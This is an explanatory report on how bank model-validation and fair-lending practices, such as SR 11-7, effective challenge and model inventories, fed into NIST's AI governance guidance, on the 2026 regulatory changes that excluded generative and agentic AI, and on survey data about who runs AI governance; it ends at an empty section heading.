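# How bank-trained risk managers are shaping corporate AI governance

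## What model validators and fair-lending teams do in banks

Corporate AI governance is the set of roles, rules and checks a company uses to decide which AI systems to build or buy, what people may use them for, and who is responsible for the results. Banks had something similar long before other companies did, because they rely on statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and how much capital to hold against losses.

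In American banks, model validators check that a model someone else built does what it should, and find where it fails. Fair-lending teams check that the bank does not discriminate unlawfully when it lends, whether a model or a loan officer makes the decision. Both have skills that AI governance seems to need, but whether those skills carry over depends a good deal on what the work in banks involves.

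### The guidance known as SR 11-7

From 2011 to 2026, the main description of the validator's job was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a 21-page document from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that carried it. The guidance was not law, but it had weight because government examiners inspect banks routinely, without waiting for a complaint or a lawsuit, and they used SR 11-7 to assess what they found. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not cover generative or agentic AI.

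The regulators said they wrote SR 11-7 because banks were applying models to more complex products and for more ambitious purposes, such as measuring risk across a whole firm. New capital rules had encouraged some of this. Earlier guidance had concentrated on validation, and the cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), describes the new text as extending that guidance to development, use and governance. The text appeared less than three years after the 2008 financial crisis but never mentions it, so any link to the crisis is an inference from the date.

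SR 11-7 defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. The inputs may be partly or wholly expert judgement, but the output must be a quantity. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on model outputs that are wrong or misused. Even a sound model becomes risky when a bank uses it in a market it was not designed for, or when customers change and nobody at the bank notices.

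The regulators' guiding principle for managing this risk was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get changes made. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers need to be separate enough from the developers to have no stake in whether the model passes. They also need the technical skill to understand the model, and the authority or senior management backing to make the business act on their findings.

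### The life of a credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank in 2022 builds a model to score its credit card applicants. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment record to estimate the probability that the applicant will default within two years. The card business owns the model. Its managers are responsible for how the model performs and how people use it, and they must submit it for validation.

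The bank first records the model in its inventory, a central list of models in use, under development or recently retired. The entry lists the model's purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions, the names of those who build and validate it, the dates of past and planned validations, and the period for which the bank expects the model to remain valid. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners, adds the model's version and whether its output feeds another model. Such links matter because a bank has to consider its models together as well as individually. For example, two models that rely on the same credit-bureau data can fail at the same time.

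Next the bank rates the model. Many banks base the rating on the model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs and how much depends on its output, though SR 11-7 contains no fixed scale. The rating helps determine how thorough the validation is and how often it is repeated. A model used to decide every card application would rate near the top.

The model then goes to validators, who did not build it, will not use it and should have no stake in whether it passes. Regulators let developers do some of the testing, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work. The validators begin with what SR 11-7 calls conceptual soundness, or whether the design makes sense. They read the documentation, question the choice of variables and check whether the data resemble the people who will apply. If the developers used only the records of existing cardholders, all of whom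 an older model had approved, the validators would want to know how the new model treats the kind of applicant the older one rejected. They also vary the inputs. If an extra hundred dollars of income moves the estimated chance of default from 4 to 9 per cent, the model is unstable. They try extreme values to find the range in which the model works.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which validators run the model on a period that the developers did not use. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers in that period a 3 per cent chance of default, about 300 should have defaulted. If defaults were independent, chance alone would keep the count between roughly 267 and 333 about 95 per cent of the time, and validators who found 400 defaults would look for a factor the developers had missed. In practice, a recession hits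 many borrowers at once, so defaults are not independent and the proper range is wider. The regulators warned that back-testing does not always give a clear answer.

Validators test how well a model ranks applicants separately from how accurate its probabilities are. A model can order applicants correctly from safest to riskiest while underestimating every applicant's probability of default. This has little effect on the choice between two applicants, but it makes the bank's forecast of its losses too low. Validators call the ability to tell good risks from bad ones "discriminatory power", which has nothing to do with discrimination law.

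If the validators find serious deficiencies, the bank should keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the developers have fixed them. For the card model, one constraint might be to score only salaried applicants, because the data contained few self-employed people. If the deficiencies cannot be fixed, the bank should reject the model. SR 11-7 gives risk-control staff the authority to restrict a model's use and to monitor whether the business stays within the limits.

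Monitoring starts when the model goes live. Staff check that the incoming data are still accurate and complete, that only approved people can alter the code, and that the system logs every change. They compare the scores with an outside benchmark, such as a vendor's model or credit-bureau data. They also count overrides, cases in which a loan officer sets the score aside. A high rate of overrides, or overrides that regularly outperform the model, often means the model needs rebuilding. Because the card model predicts two years ahead, the bank cannot wait for a full back-test, so staff also track early-warning measures, such as missed payments in the first few months.

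At least once a year, the bank reviews whether the model still works as intended and whether the existing validation is enough. The review may simply confirm the earlier work. If the model changes materially, the bank should validate the new version before using it.

Internal auditors come last. They check that the inventory is complete, that validations happened on time, and that the validators had the skill, independence and standing to report problems, but they do not validate the models again. An auditor who helped to validate models must not assess the overall system.

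Much the same applies to a model the bank buys. If the vendor refuses to show its code, the validators have to rely more on varying the inputs, on benchmarks and on the bank's own outcomes. The bank is still responsible for validating its own use of the model, and the regulators wanted it to have a contingency plan in case the vendor withdrew the model.

### The three lines of defence

Bankers call this division of labour the three lines of defence. The term does not appear in SR 11-7, which in 2011 divided the roles into ownership, controls and compliance, and covered internal audit under a separate heading. The OCC used it in its 2021 handbook to describe a system that many banks already had, formally or informally. The first line is the business that creates the risk, which in the example is the card business. The second line is an independent risk function, which includes the validators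 and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board.

Validators are not always fully separate from developers. The two groups tend to have very similar training, and the OCC cautioned that they may consult one another informally in ways that jeopardise their independence. In small banks, the same unit may both build and check models. In such cases the OCC looked for extra controls, such as a committee that settles disagreements between developers and validators. The manager responsible for both would normally abstain from the committee's vote.

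### Fair lending

A validator can pass a model that a fair-lending analyst would stop, because a model can predict defaults accurately and still approve one group of applicants far less often than another. Fair-lending analysts, rather than validators, assess whether that difference is lawful.

The central fair-lending statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which bars creditors from discriminating against applicants on grounds that include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age (Mayer Brown, 2026). Lawyers distinguish two ways a lender might discriminate. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic, for example when a loan officer coaches white applicants through the paperwork but not Black applicants, or when a model takes sex as an input and gives women lower scores. Disparate impact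 is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. For example, a lender that refuses all small mortgages may shut out more applicants from a group that tends to live where houses are cheap.

Even where the law recognises disparate-impact claims, a rule with a disparate impact can be lawful if the lender has a good reason for it. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from lawyers who want to keep disparate-impact liability, Rouzer (2026) describes its target as practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification.

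The two kinds of discrimination require different tests. To find disparate treatment, compliance staff check a model's inputs for protected characteristics and close stand-ins such as neighbourhood, and compare how loan officers handled similar applicants. Disparate impact can't be found by reading a neutral rule, so analysts statistically compare results for whole groups, usually starting with approval rates. This is harder with complex models. The OCC noted that individually harmless variables can interact to produce a disparity, and that a model's complexity may hide the source of the disparity.

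Compliance officers, like validators, belong to the second line of defence. The OCC also listed data bias among the things internal auditors should assess. Banks and other lenders hire outside consulting and compliance firms to find out whether they are breaking fair-lending law, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) names two companies in this field: BLDS, which performs statistical and economic analysis for financial institutions, and SolasAI, which develops software.

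Both companies are suing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under ECOA. For decades those rules, known as Regulation B, contained an "effects test" that allowed claims of disparate impact. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the test and declared that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on 21 July, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments in the companies' case will run until January 2027. Civil rights and community development groups filed a second suit in October. Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. Disparate treatment remains unlawful under ECOA, which nobody in these cases disputes.

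### How frontier AI differs from a credit model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. These systems are built around a neural network that a developer trains on vast amounts of text, code and often images, and then trains further to follow instructions.

The card model produces one number for one purpose. People use a frontier model to summarise contracts, write software, draft a complaint or talk through a medical worry, and its developer cannot list all the uses in advance. This makes it awkward to validate the way a bank does, by starting from a clear statement of purpose and testing whether the model serves it. Because its output is usually text or code, a frontier model may not always count as a "model" under the 2011 definition. In 2021 the OCC noted that AI outputs are not always quantitative and advised banks to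 match their controls to the risk of the task, whether or not they classified the system as a model.

An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a computer's command line. The model chooses a step, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. A credit score has no effect until a person or a fixed rule acts on it. By contrast, an agent handling a credit application could request missing documents, write to the applicant and change the bank's records, so its mistakes may have consequences before anyone reviews them.

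Frontier developers also release new versions several times a year, sometimes within weeks of each other, and a company that rents a model over the internet may have little say in when the developer retires an old version. A system's behaviour can change even when the underlying network doesn't, if somebody rewrites its instructions or gives it new tools or documents.

Some people inside banks think agentic AI strains their validation methods. In *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, Sharma (2026), a leader of model risk work at Citigroup, argues that SR 11-7 was written on the assumption that models have a bounded scope, stable parameters and decisions that a reviewer can reconstruct afterwards. Sharma argues that agentic systems may change materially between validations without any formal redevelopment to trigger a new check. Sharma would keep independent validation and effective challenge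 and add more continuous monitoring. This is a practitioner's argument without data, and it makes the older regime sound more static than it was. Regulators already wanted monitoring between reviews in 2011, and by 2021 the OCC was writing about AI models whose parameters change frequently as new data arrive.

The bank practices rest on three assumptions. The first is that a validated model stays as it was tested until somebody makes a change that the bank can see and review. The second is that the bank can quantify, at least roughly, the losses a model might cause and weigh them against its benefits. The third is that unfairness shows up as a gap in outcomes between groups, which an analyst can measure.

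## Documents: how bank guidance entered AI standards

If bank practice shaped AI governance, the documents that AI governance teams work from should show some trace of it. In the United States, the obvious document to check is the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, published this voluntary framework in January 2023 for organisations of any kind.

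The framework has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, each with a set of outcomes that an organisation should aim for. One outcome is an inventory of the organisation's AI systems. The framework cites few sources, and its definition of risk comes from ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any organisation. For AI governance practices, NIST refers readers to the Playbook, an online companion with suggested actions and references for each outcome. Like the framework, the Playbook is voluntary, and organisations can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

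NIST cites bank guidance under 12 of the 19 outcomes in *Govern*, the Playbook's governance section. It cites SR 11-7 under eight of them and the OCC's 2021 handbook for examiners under the other four. Under three of the eight, it also cites Guideline E-23, the Canadian bank supervisor's equivalent of SR 11-7.

NIST lists some other sources more often than banking ones. An AI accountability framework from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, appears under 16 of the 19 outcomes, and World Economic Forum guides to Singapore's AI governance framework appear under 11. Both sources belong to a set of general resources that changes little from one outcome to the next, so the counts overstate their relevance to any particular outcome. NIST chose the bank references more specifically, in one case citing a particular page.

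### Eight practices compared

The table grades eight practices in the Playbook by the strength of the evidence linking them to bank guidance. The clearest evidence is a direct citation, where NIST names a bank source beside the practice. Shared wording is weaker, because both documents could have taken a phrase from a third. Similarity in practice alone is weaker still, because auditors, engineers and security staff have often arrived at similar practices for their own reasons.

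| Practice | Bank source | Where it appears in the Playbook | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models | OCC handbook | Govern 1.6 | Direct citation, with page number |
| Effective challenge | SR 11-7 | Govern 4.1 | Direct citation and shared wording |
| Controls on bought-in models | SR 11-7, OCC handbook | Govern 6.1 and 6.2 | Direct citation |
| Testers independent of developers | SR 11-7, OCC handbook | Govern 2.1 | Direct citation, but software engineers have the same practice |
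| Rating models by risk (tiering) | SR 11-7 | Govern 1.3 | Direct citation, but the method is common to most risk management |
| Three lines of defence | OCC handbook | Govern 4.1 | Shared wording, which auditing could explain |
| Testing for disparate impact | Fair-lending practice | Govern 1.1 | Direct citation of a fair-lending article, but the concept comes from civil rights law |
| Monitoring and overrides | SR 11-7 | Govern 1.5 | Resemblance only |

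The inventory has the best-documented origin. NIST describes inventories of AI systems as a common element of "traditional model risk management" and cites the page of the OCC handbook that covers them. It also values them for the reasons a bank would, because a complete inventory lets staff find out when a model was last updated or how many models the organisation uses. A partial inventory may be less useful, so NIST would prefer organisations to include every system, or at least the high-risk ones.

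"Effective challenge" is the most distinctive borrowing. In NIST's version, experts with the "authority and stature" to make changes question important decisions about how a system is designed and used. The regulators also used the word "stature" in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance, which NIST cites on the same page. The two groups of officials are unlikely to have come up with this phrase separately.

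Effective challenge changed somewhat when NIST adopted it. In a bank, it requires reviewers who have no stake in whether the model passes. NIST calls it a "culture-based practice" and offers it to smaller organisations that can't maintain three separate lines of defence. NIST's definition includes expertise and authority but not independence, which it recommends under a different outcome. A start-up whose engineers criticise each other's designs could therefore reasonably believe it was following the Playbook, although a bank examiner in 2015 would not have accepted this as validation.

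NIST also lists red-teaming, along with the three lines of defence and model audits, as a way to promote effective challenge. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails, and it came to AI from the military and computer security. So NIST was combining several traditions even on the page that draws most on banking.

The three lines of defence are harder to attribute to bank guidance. NIST says that organisations "in some industries" use them. It cites bank guidance there, including SR 11-7, which never uses the term, but it doesn't cite the OCC handbook, which does. The Institute of Internal Auditors had been recommending the three lines to companies of every kind since 2013, so NIST could have taken the idea from outside banking.

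NIST's advice on independent testing may have come from bank guidance, software engineering or both. Under Govern 2.1, NIST describes testers who are independent of developers and who report through a risk function or directly to executives. This is close to how a bank organises validation, and NIST cites the American and Canadian bank guidance for it. But software engineers have long practised "independent verification and validation", and NIST cites their standard for it, IEEE 1012, under two other outcomes. NIST's stated reasons for independence also go a little beyond the regulators' concern with incentives, to include groupthink and the reluctance to abandon a project that has already cost a lot.

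The NIST Playbook cites SR 11-7 on risk ratings, but that guidance may explain little about where the ratings came from. NIST recommends estimating a possible harm's impact and likelihood, combining the two into a score, and placing the score on a scale such as red, amber and green. SR 11-7 contains no such formula, and safety engineers and project managers have used similar ones for decades. NIST also cites an article from the Global Association of Risk Professionals, a professional body for financial risk managers, so it may have taken this widely used method directly from bankers. In its ratings, the Playbook inherits part of the assumption that losses can be quantified, though NIST allows purely qualitative scales and includes human and environmental losses that cannot be remedied.

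NIST's guidance on bought-in AI systems closely follows bank regulators' guidance. NIST suggests that organisations govern a vendor's AI as they do their own, test it thoroughly and have a fallback in case it fails. Bank regulators had asked for all of this in 2011, and NIST cites them for both of its outcomes on bought-in systems. It also cites their 2021 proposal about suppliers in general.

Documentation practices in AI standards draw on both banking and machine-learning research, and the sources are too mixed to grade the banks' influence. NIST cites the bank guidance SR 11-7 alongside "model cards" and "datasheets", short standard descriptions of models and datasets that machine-learning researchers proposed around 2018. Both groups wanted a written record of what a model is for and where it fails. Bankers wanted it so that someone else could check the model or take it over. The researchers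 also hoped to inform outsiders.

Overrides in bank guidance and in NIST's AI guidance are less alike than the shared term suggests. Banks treat overrides as a sign of a poor model. NIST's "appeal and override" lets a person flag a problem so that a human can decide the case. NIST attributes the practice to information technology management, and every reference it lists under that outcome is to one of its own cybersecurity publications.

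NIST defines disparate impact much as a fair-lending lawyer would and warns that tests for it are "not applied uniformly" in law. Lenders will recognize its caution that some methods of reducing a disparity use demographic data and may themselves amount to disparate treatment. Its references include *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (2021), an article by Patrick Hall and colleagues, and a source on AI hiring tools. American courts developed disparate-impact law in employment cases before anyone applied it to credit, so a test for disparate impact in an AI standard did not necessarily come from a bank.

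NIST's separate report on bias in AI, Special Publication 1270, takes a wider view than fair-lending analysts do. It distinguishes systemic, statistical and human bias, and treats datasets, testing and human factors as three separate challenges. A gap in approval rates might be a symptom of any of these. Anyone following the report would therefore have to examine how people use a system and the institutions around it, as well as its results for each group. NIST also accepts that no AI system can have zero risk of bias. Bank regulators have likewise conceded that some model risk remains even after good validation, but most people who manage risk believe something similar, so the resemblance hardly needs explaining.

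### Britain, Singapore and the US Treasury

Supervisors outside the United States also brought these ideas to AI through bank guidance. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They apply to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit model risk.

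The British definition of a model repeats most of the American definition in SR 11-7, from 2011, almost word for word, which is strong evidence that it was based on the American one. But SR 11-7 required a model's output to be quantitative, while the British regulators also allow qualitative output. This small change makes it much easier to treat a system that writes text as a model. The Prudential Regulation Authority also wants validation to provide independent and "effective" challenge, a term the American guidance uses too.

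Singapore has two relevant lines of guidance. The first, the Model AI Governance Framework of 2019, is for companies in general. NIST often lists the framework's companion guides, so it was borrowing from Singapore as well as from banks. The second comes from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, which issued principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for financial firms in 2018. In December 2024 it published a paper on AI model risk management based on a review of banks, and in November 2025 it proposed guidelines for all financial institutions that would cover generative AI and agents. The proposal includes an AI inventory and an assessment of how much risk each use carries. The regulator explicitly presents all this as an extension of model risk management.

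In February 2026 the US Treasury released an AI risk framework for financial firms that adapts NIST's. A bank that adopts it may be getting back, through NIST, ideas about inventories and independent review that came from bank risk managers, with additions from computer security and machine learning. This makes later documents poor evidence of direct influence from banking. If a company's AI policy in 2026 includes an inventory, the company could have taken the idea from a banker, from NIST, or from a consultant who learned it from either.

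### What changed in SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026, two months after the Treasury's release, the bank regulators withdrew the texts that NIST had cited. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The OCC rescinded its 2021 handbook the same day, as well as a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and an appendix on the compliance issues those models raise.

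The regulators narrowed the definition of a model. It now covers only "complex" quantitative methods, and it refers to statistical, economic or financial theories but no longer to mathematical ones. The Federal Reserve explicitly excludes simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules without any such theory behind it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell infers in a client memo, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies wanted fewer systems to count as models.

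The regulators also rewrote the definition of model risk. The 2011 version covered adverse consequences of any kind from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs, while the 2026 version covers "adverse financial consequences" associated with models and no longer mentions error or misuse. Suppose the card model from the previous section wrongly turns down a thousand people who would have repaid. The bank loses some interest, which is a financial consequence. The applicants may lose much more, but on a literal reading of the new definition, their losses count only if they eventually cost the bank money, for example through a lawsuit. The harms the regulators listed in 2011 were also mostly harms to the bank, including damage to its reputation, but the older wording left validators more room to raise harm to customers as model risk. AI governance teams outside banks usually want to count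 such harm, and so does NIST.

The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC had no such threshold, and the FDIC set one of $1 billion when it adopted that guidance in 2017. Sullivan & Cromwell notes that $30 billion seems to match the OCC's upper limit for community banks. The new guidance may still be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

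The regulators also stated that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 had referred repeatedly to supervisory expectations, and bankers could not be sure what would happen if they ignored that guidance. A footnote to the new statement still allows examiners to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The FDIC's summary, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), makes this limit clearer by stating that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism.

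The new guidance also drops several specific instructions. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the 2011 text called for a review of each model at least once a year and suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their work, while the new one sets no timetable and gives little detail on how to secure independence. The board no longer has to approve the policies each year. The regulators also no longer explicitly ask for a contingency plan in case a vendor withdraws a model, although NIST's Playbook still recommends something similar, based on the old guidance. According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of a validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on how the bank organises its risk function. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, provided the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers extra controls.

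The regulators kept effective challenge and the three main parts of validation: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring. Most of what they removed was detail that let an examiner establish, without much argument, whether a bank was doing these things.

### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

In the third footnote, the regulators made the exclusion that matters most for AI governance: they left generative and agentic AI models out of the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 still covers other AI models, such as a machine learning model that scores card applicants, but it does not cover an agent that collects applicants' documents and writes to them. The regulators also told banks to use their existing risk management and governance to determine what controls the excluded systems need, so those systems are not exempt from oversight altogether.

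The footnote gives a reason for the exclusion but no supporting argument, and people have read it in two ways. On one reading, the regulators recognised that the method does not fit the excluded systems. Validation as banks practise it needs a defined purpose, a measurable output and a model that stays the same for a while, and there is a serious argument that a language model is not a "model" in this sense. Sharma, the Citigroup model risk specialist, had a similar mismatch in mind. If this reading is right, the regulators left a gap in their guidance to banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* takes roughly this view of the result, that bankers will have to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, themselves.

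The other reading is about timing. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework and that more guidance is coming. In the meantime, a bank's existing obligations still apply. The article also suggests a motive for the wider revision: SR 11-7 was meant to reduce the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models.

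Lobbying may have played a part too. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, told the White House's science office that model risk guidance was one of the things holding back AI in banking. The association asked the government to clarify how the guidance applied to AI and to take a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" (CBA, 2025). The revision six months later was more flexible. But it excluded generative AI instead of clarifying how the guidance applied to it, so the submission does not explain the footnote very well.

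The regulators gave some support to the second reading. The OCC announced in April that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future", asking about model risk management in general and generative and agentic AI in particular. By early December 2026, there was no sign that they had issued it.

Supervision of banks' AI continued anyway. By June, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, went further. Their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A week later, Pape reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to reverse the federal agencies' course on agentic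 AI (2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). By October, bank regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), released on 4 November, is the best evidence on how to read the exclusion. It is a framework for bank examiners and covers ordinary AI, which the administration renamed "super intelligence" following an executive order that autumn. The OCC (2026) explains that the framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 excludes. Its sixteen components include risk classification, testing, documentation, "independent challenge" and one titled "Model Risk Management Extensions".

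The OCC's framework suggests that regulators still see some use for bank methods in generative AI, though it does not simply apply the old rules. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that certain model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. Banks may adapt how often and how much they check a system, and how independent the checkers are. They can consider how fast the system changes, whether the same input always produces the same output, and how far the bank relies on a vendor that updates its model continuously. Much the same features make people doubt whether validation suits generative AI at all.

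The OCC also changed the basis for rating risk. In SR 26-2, a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity. In the November framework, the OCC suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given them and how closely people supervise the results. It says, for example, that a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Under SR 26-2, the simple agent might not count as a model.

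Both readings were partly right. The OCC did follow up with a framework, which kept the vocabulary of model risk management but loosened the parts that assume a stable model. But the framework is guidance only for the OCC's own examiners. Morrison Foerster stresses that it creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, and the OCC intends to keep revising it. The agencies had still not issued the joint guidance that the April announcement seemed to promise.

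NIST is revising its AI framework and will update the Playbook afterwards. The bank documents cited in the Playbook no longer apply, and their replacement explicitly excludes the kind of AI that most of NIST's readers now want to govern. NIST could keep the old citations as history, cite the OCC's looser framework, or drop the bank sources and keep the practices. If it dropped the sources, future readers would find inventories and effective challenge in the Playbook but not where they came from.

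### What a citation can prove

A citation shows that NIST knew the bank guidance and thought it relevant, but not that NIST would have written something different without it. Since 2014, NIST had asked organisations in its cybersecurity framework to inventory their hardware and software. Someone at NIST could have started from that idea, looked for a precedent that involved models, found the OCC handbook, and written the same page.

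Historians who trace how manuscripts were copied give more weight to shared oddities than to shared correct readings, because two scribes can easily get the same thing right without having seen each other's work. By that standard, the phrase "effective challenge" is much better evidence of borrowing than independent testing is, and the overlap between the British and American definitions of a model is better evidence than both countries' regulators wanting models monitored.

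A missing citation is weak evidence that bank guidance had no influence. Someone who spent ten years validating models at a bank might write an AI policy from habit and cite nothing. Such people may have brought more of the banks' practices to other companies than any document did.

Readers also cannot tell from the texts whether anyone follows them. A company can adopt the Playbook, fill in an inventory and appoint reviewers whom the product team ignores. In banks, examiners reduced this risk under SR 11-7 by regularly checking the reviewers' findings and what the business had done about them. NIST has no examiners, so it could pass on the practices but not the inspections that had made banks take them seriously.

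## Surveys and career records: who does AI governance work

If former bank staff carried these practices to other companies, those staff should appear in surveys of who does AI governance and in published career records. The surveys cover hundreds of organisations but usually record which department does the work, not where its staff trained. Career records show where people trained, but each covers only one person, usually someone senior enough to have a published biography.

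### Which departments do the work

The most detailed survey comes from the IAPP (International Association of Privacy Professionals) and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) analyses survey responses from more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, collected in spring 2024. Respondents named the department with primary responsibility for AI governance at their organisation, and any others that had additional duties or would soon have them.

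| Department | Primary responsibility | Additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 57% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 55% |
| Information technology | 17% | 52% |
| Data governance | 10% | 44% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 35% |
| Security | 5% | 53% |
| Risk management | 4% | 40% |

Audit or internal control had additional duties at 25 per cent of organisations. Privacy had or expected some role at roughly 79 per cent, and risk management at roughly 44 per cent. These totals add the survey's two columns, which do not count any department twice. Risk managers were therefore often involved in AI governance but seldom led it.

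The IAPP's at-a-glance summary of the results lists ten departments with additional duties but omits risk management, which would have ranked sixth. Anyone who read only the summary might conclude that risk managers had less to do with AI than vendor managers, who made the list at 24 per cent.

The reporting lines look even less like a bank's. The most senior person in AI governance reported to the general counsel or head of legal at 23 per cent of organisations, to the chief executive at 17 per cent, to the chief information officer at 14 per cent and to a chief risk officer at only 4 per cent. Even where risk management had primary responsibility, only 36 per cent reported to a chief risk officer, or fewer than a dozen organisations in the survey. Of all the organisations with that reporting line, 32 per cent had more than 80,000 employees, compared with 11 per cent of all respondents.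 Some of these may be big banks.

These figures are only a rough measure of bank influence. A risk manager at a manufacturer may have spent a career on insurance and factory safety and never validated a model, while "legal and compliance" could include someone who used to run fair-lending tests. Sentinella and colleagues conclude that AI requires expertise in model risk management as well as computer science. That is a notable concession from a privacy association, but it is an opinion about what companies need rather than evidence of whom they employ.

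The report also describes AI governance at seven companies. Even at Mastercard, one of the closest of these to banking, the programme grew out of the privacy and data strategy teams, which had worked together on complying with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Mastercard integrated its AI reviews into a company-wide risk framework, and its chief privacy officer co-chairs the council that reviews high-risk uses. At IBM, the chief privacy office took on AI governance, and at Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department did.

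Companies also seem to staff AI governance mainly from within. Nearly all respondents expected to need more people for it over the following year, 9.8 more on average, yet only 8 per cent said their organisation was recruiting AI governance professionals. This favours privacy staff and lawyers, whom most large companies already employ. Few companies outside finance have model validators to reassign. The rest would have to hire them from a bank, and not many companies were hiring in 2024.

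### How the sample tilts the result

The IAPP surveys the people it can reach, who mostly work in privacy. It sent its 2025 governance survey to its own members (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025, *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*). In its salary survey that spring, at least 77 per cent of respondents held an IAPP certificate (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025, *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*). The 2024 respondents probably came from much the same group. Privacy officers know what their own department does about AI, but those at banks may see little of the validators' work. A bank that leaves AI entirely to its validators might have nobody who would answer such a survey.

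IANS, a security research company, and the recruiters Artico Search asked 514 chief information security officers which executive was accountable for AI governance. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports that the security chief was accountable at 26 per cent of companies with revenue under $1 billion, 11 per cent of those between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 7 per cent of larger ones, or about 18 per cent of the whole sample. In the IAPP's survey, security had primary responsibility at 5 per cent. The difference in who was surveyed probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it, because the two surveys also asked different questions about two years apart.

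The most common owner in this survey was the security chief at the smallest companies, the chief information officer at mid-sized ones and a chief AI officer at the largest. Chief risk officers did not come first here either. Between 15 and 19 per cent of respondents said no single executive was accountable. A survey of bank risk managers would no doubt find more risk managers in charge, but it would be biased in the opposite direction.

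Sentinella and colleagues also use their survey to argue that some departments are better suited than others to run AI governance. Where privacy was in charge, 67 per cent of respondents felt at least somewhat confident of complying with the EU's AI Act, compared with 36 per cent where IT was. Where audit was in charge, 38 per cent were not confident at all, and the report concludes that audit is a poor candidate. But the survey measured confidence, not compliance, and it is an auditor's job to doubt that the company is complying. The audit group also seems to have been tiny. The percentages given for it are all multiples of one-eighth, so the 38 per cent may be three people out of eight.

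There appears to be no 2026 edition of the report. Instead, the IAPP published a classification of AI governance jobs in September 2026. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* sorts the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. The IAPP based the classification on its own surveys and on job profiles it collected from January to July 2026. Risk and assurance are the types most like a validator's job, but the classification doesn't give the number of people in each. The IAPP took its template for describing jobs from the EU's cybersecurity agency, so security has influenced how the profession describes itself.

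### Job advertisements

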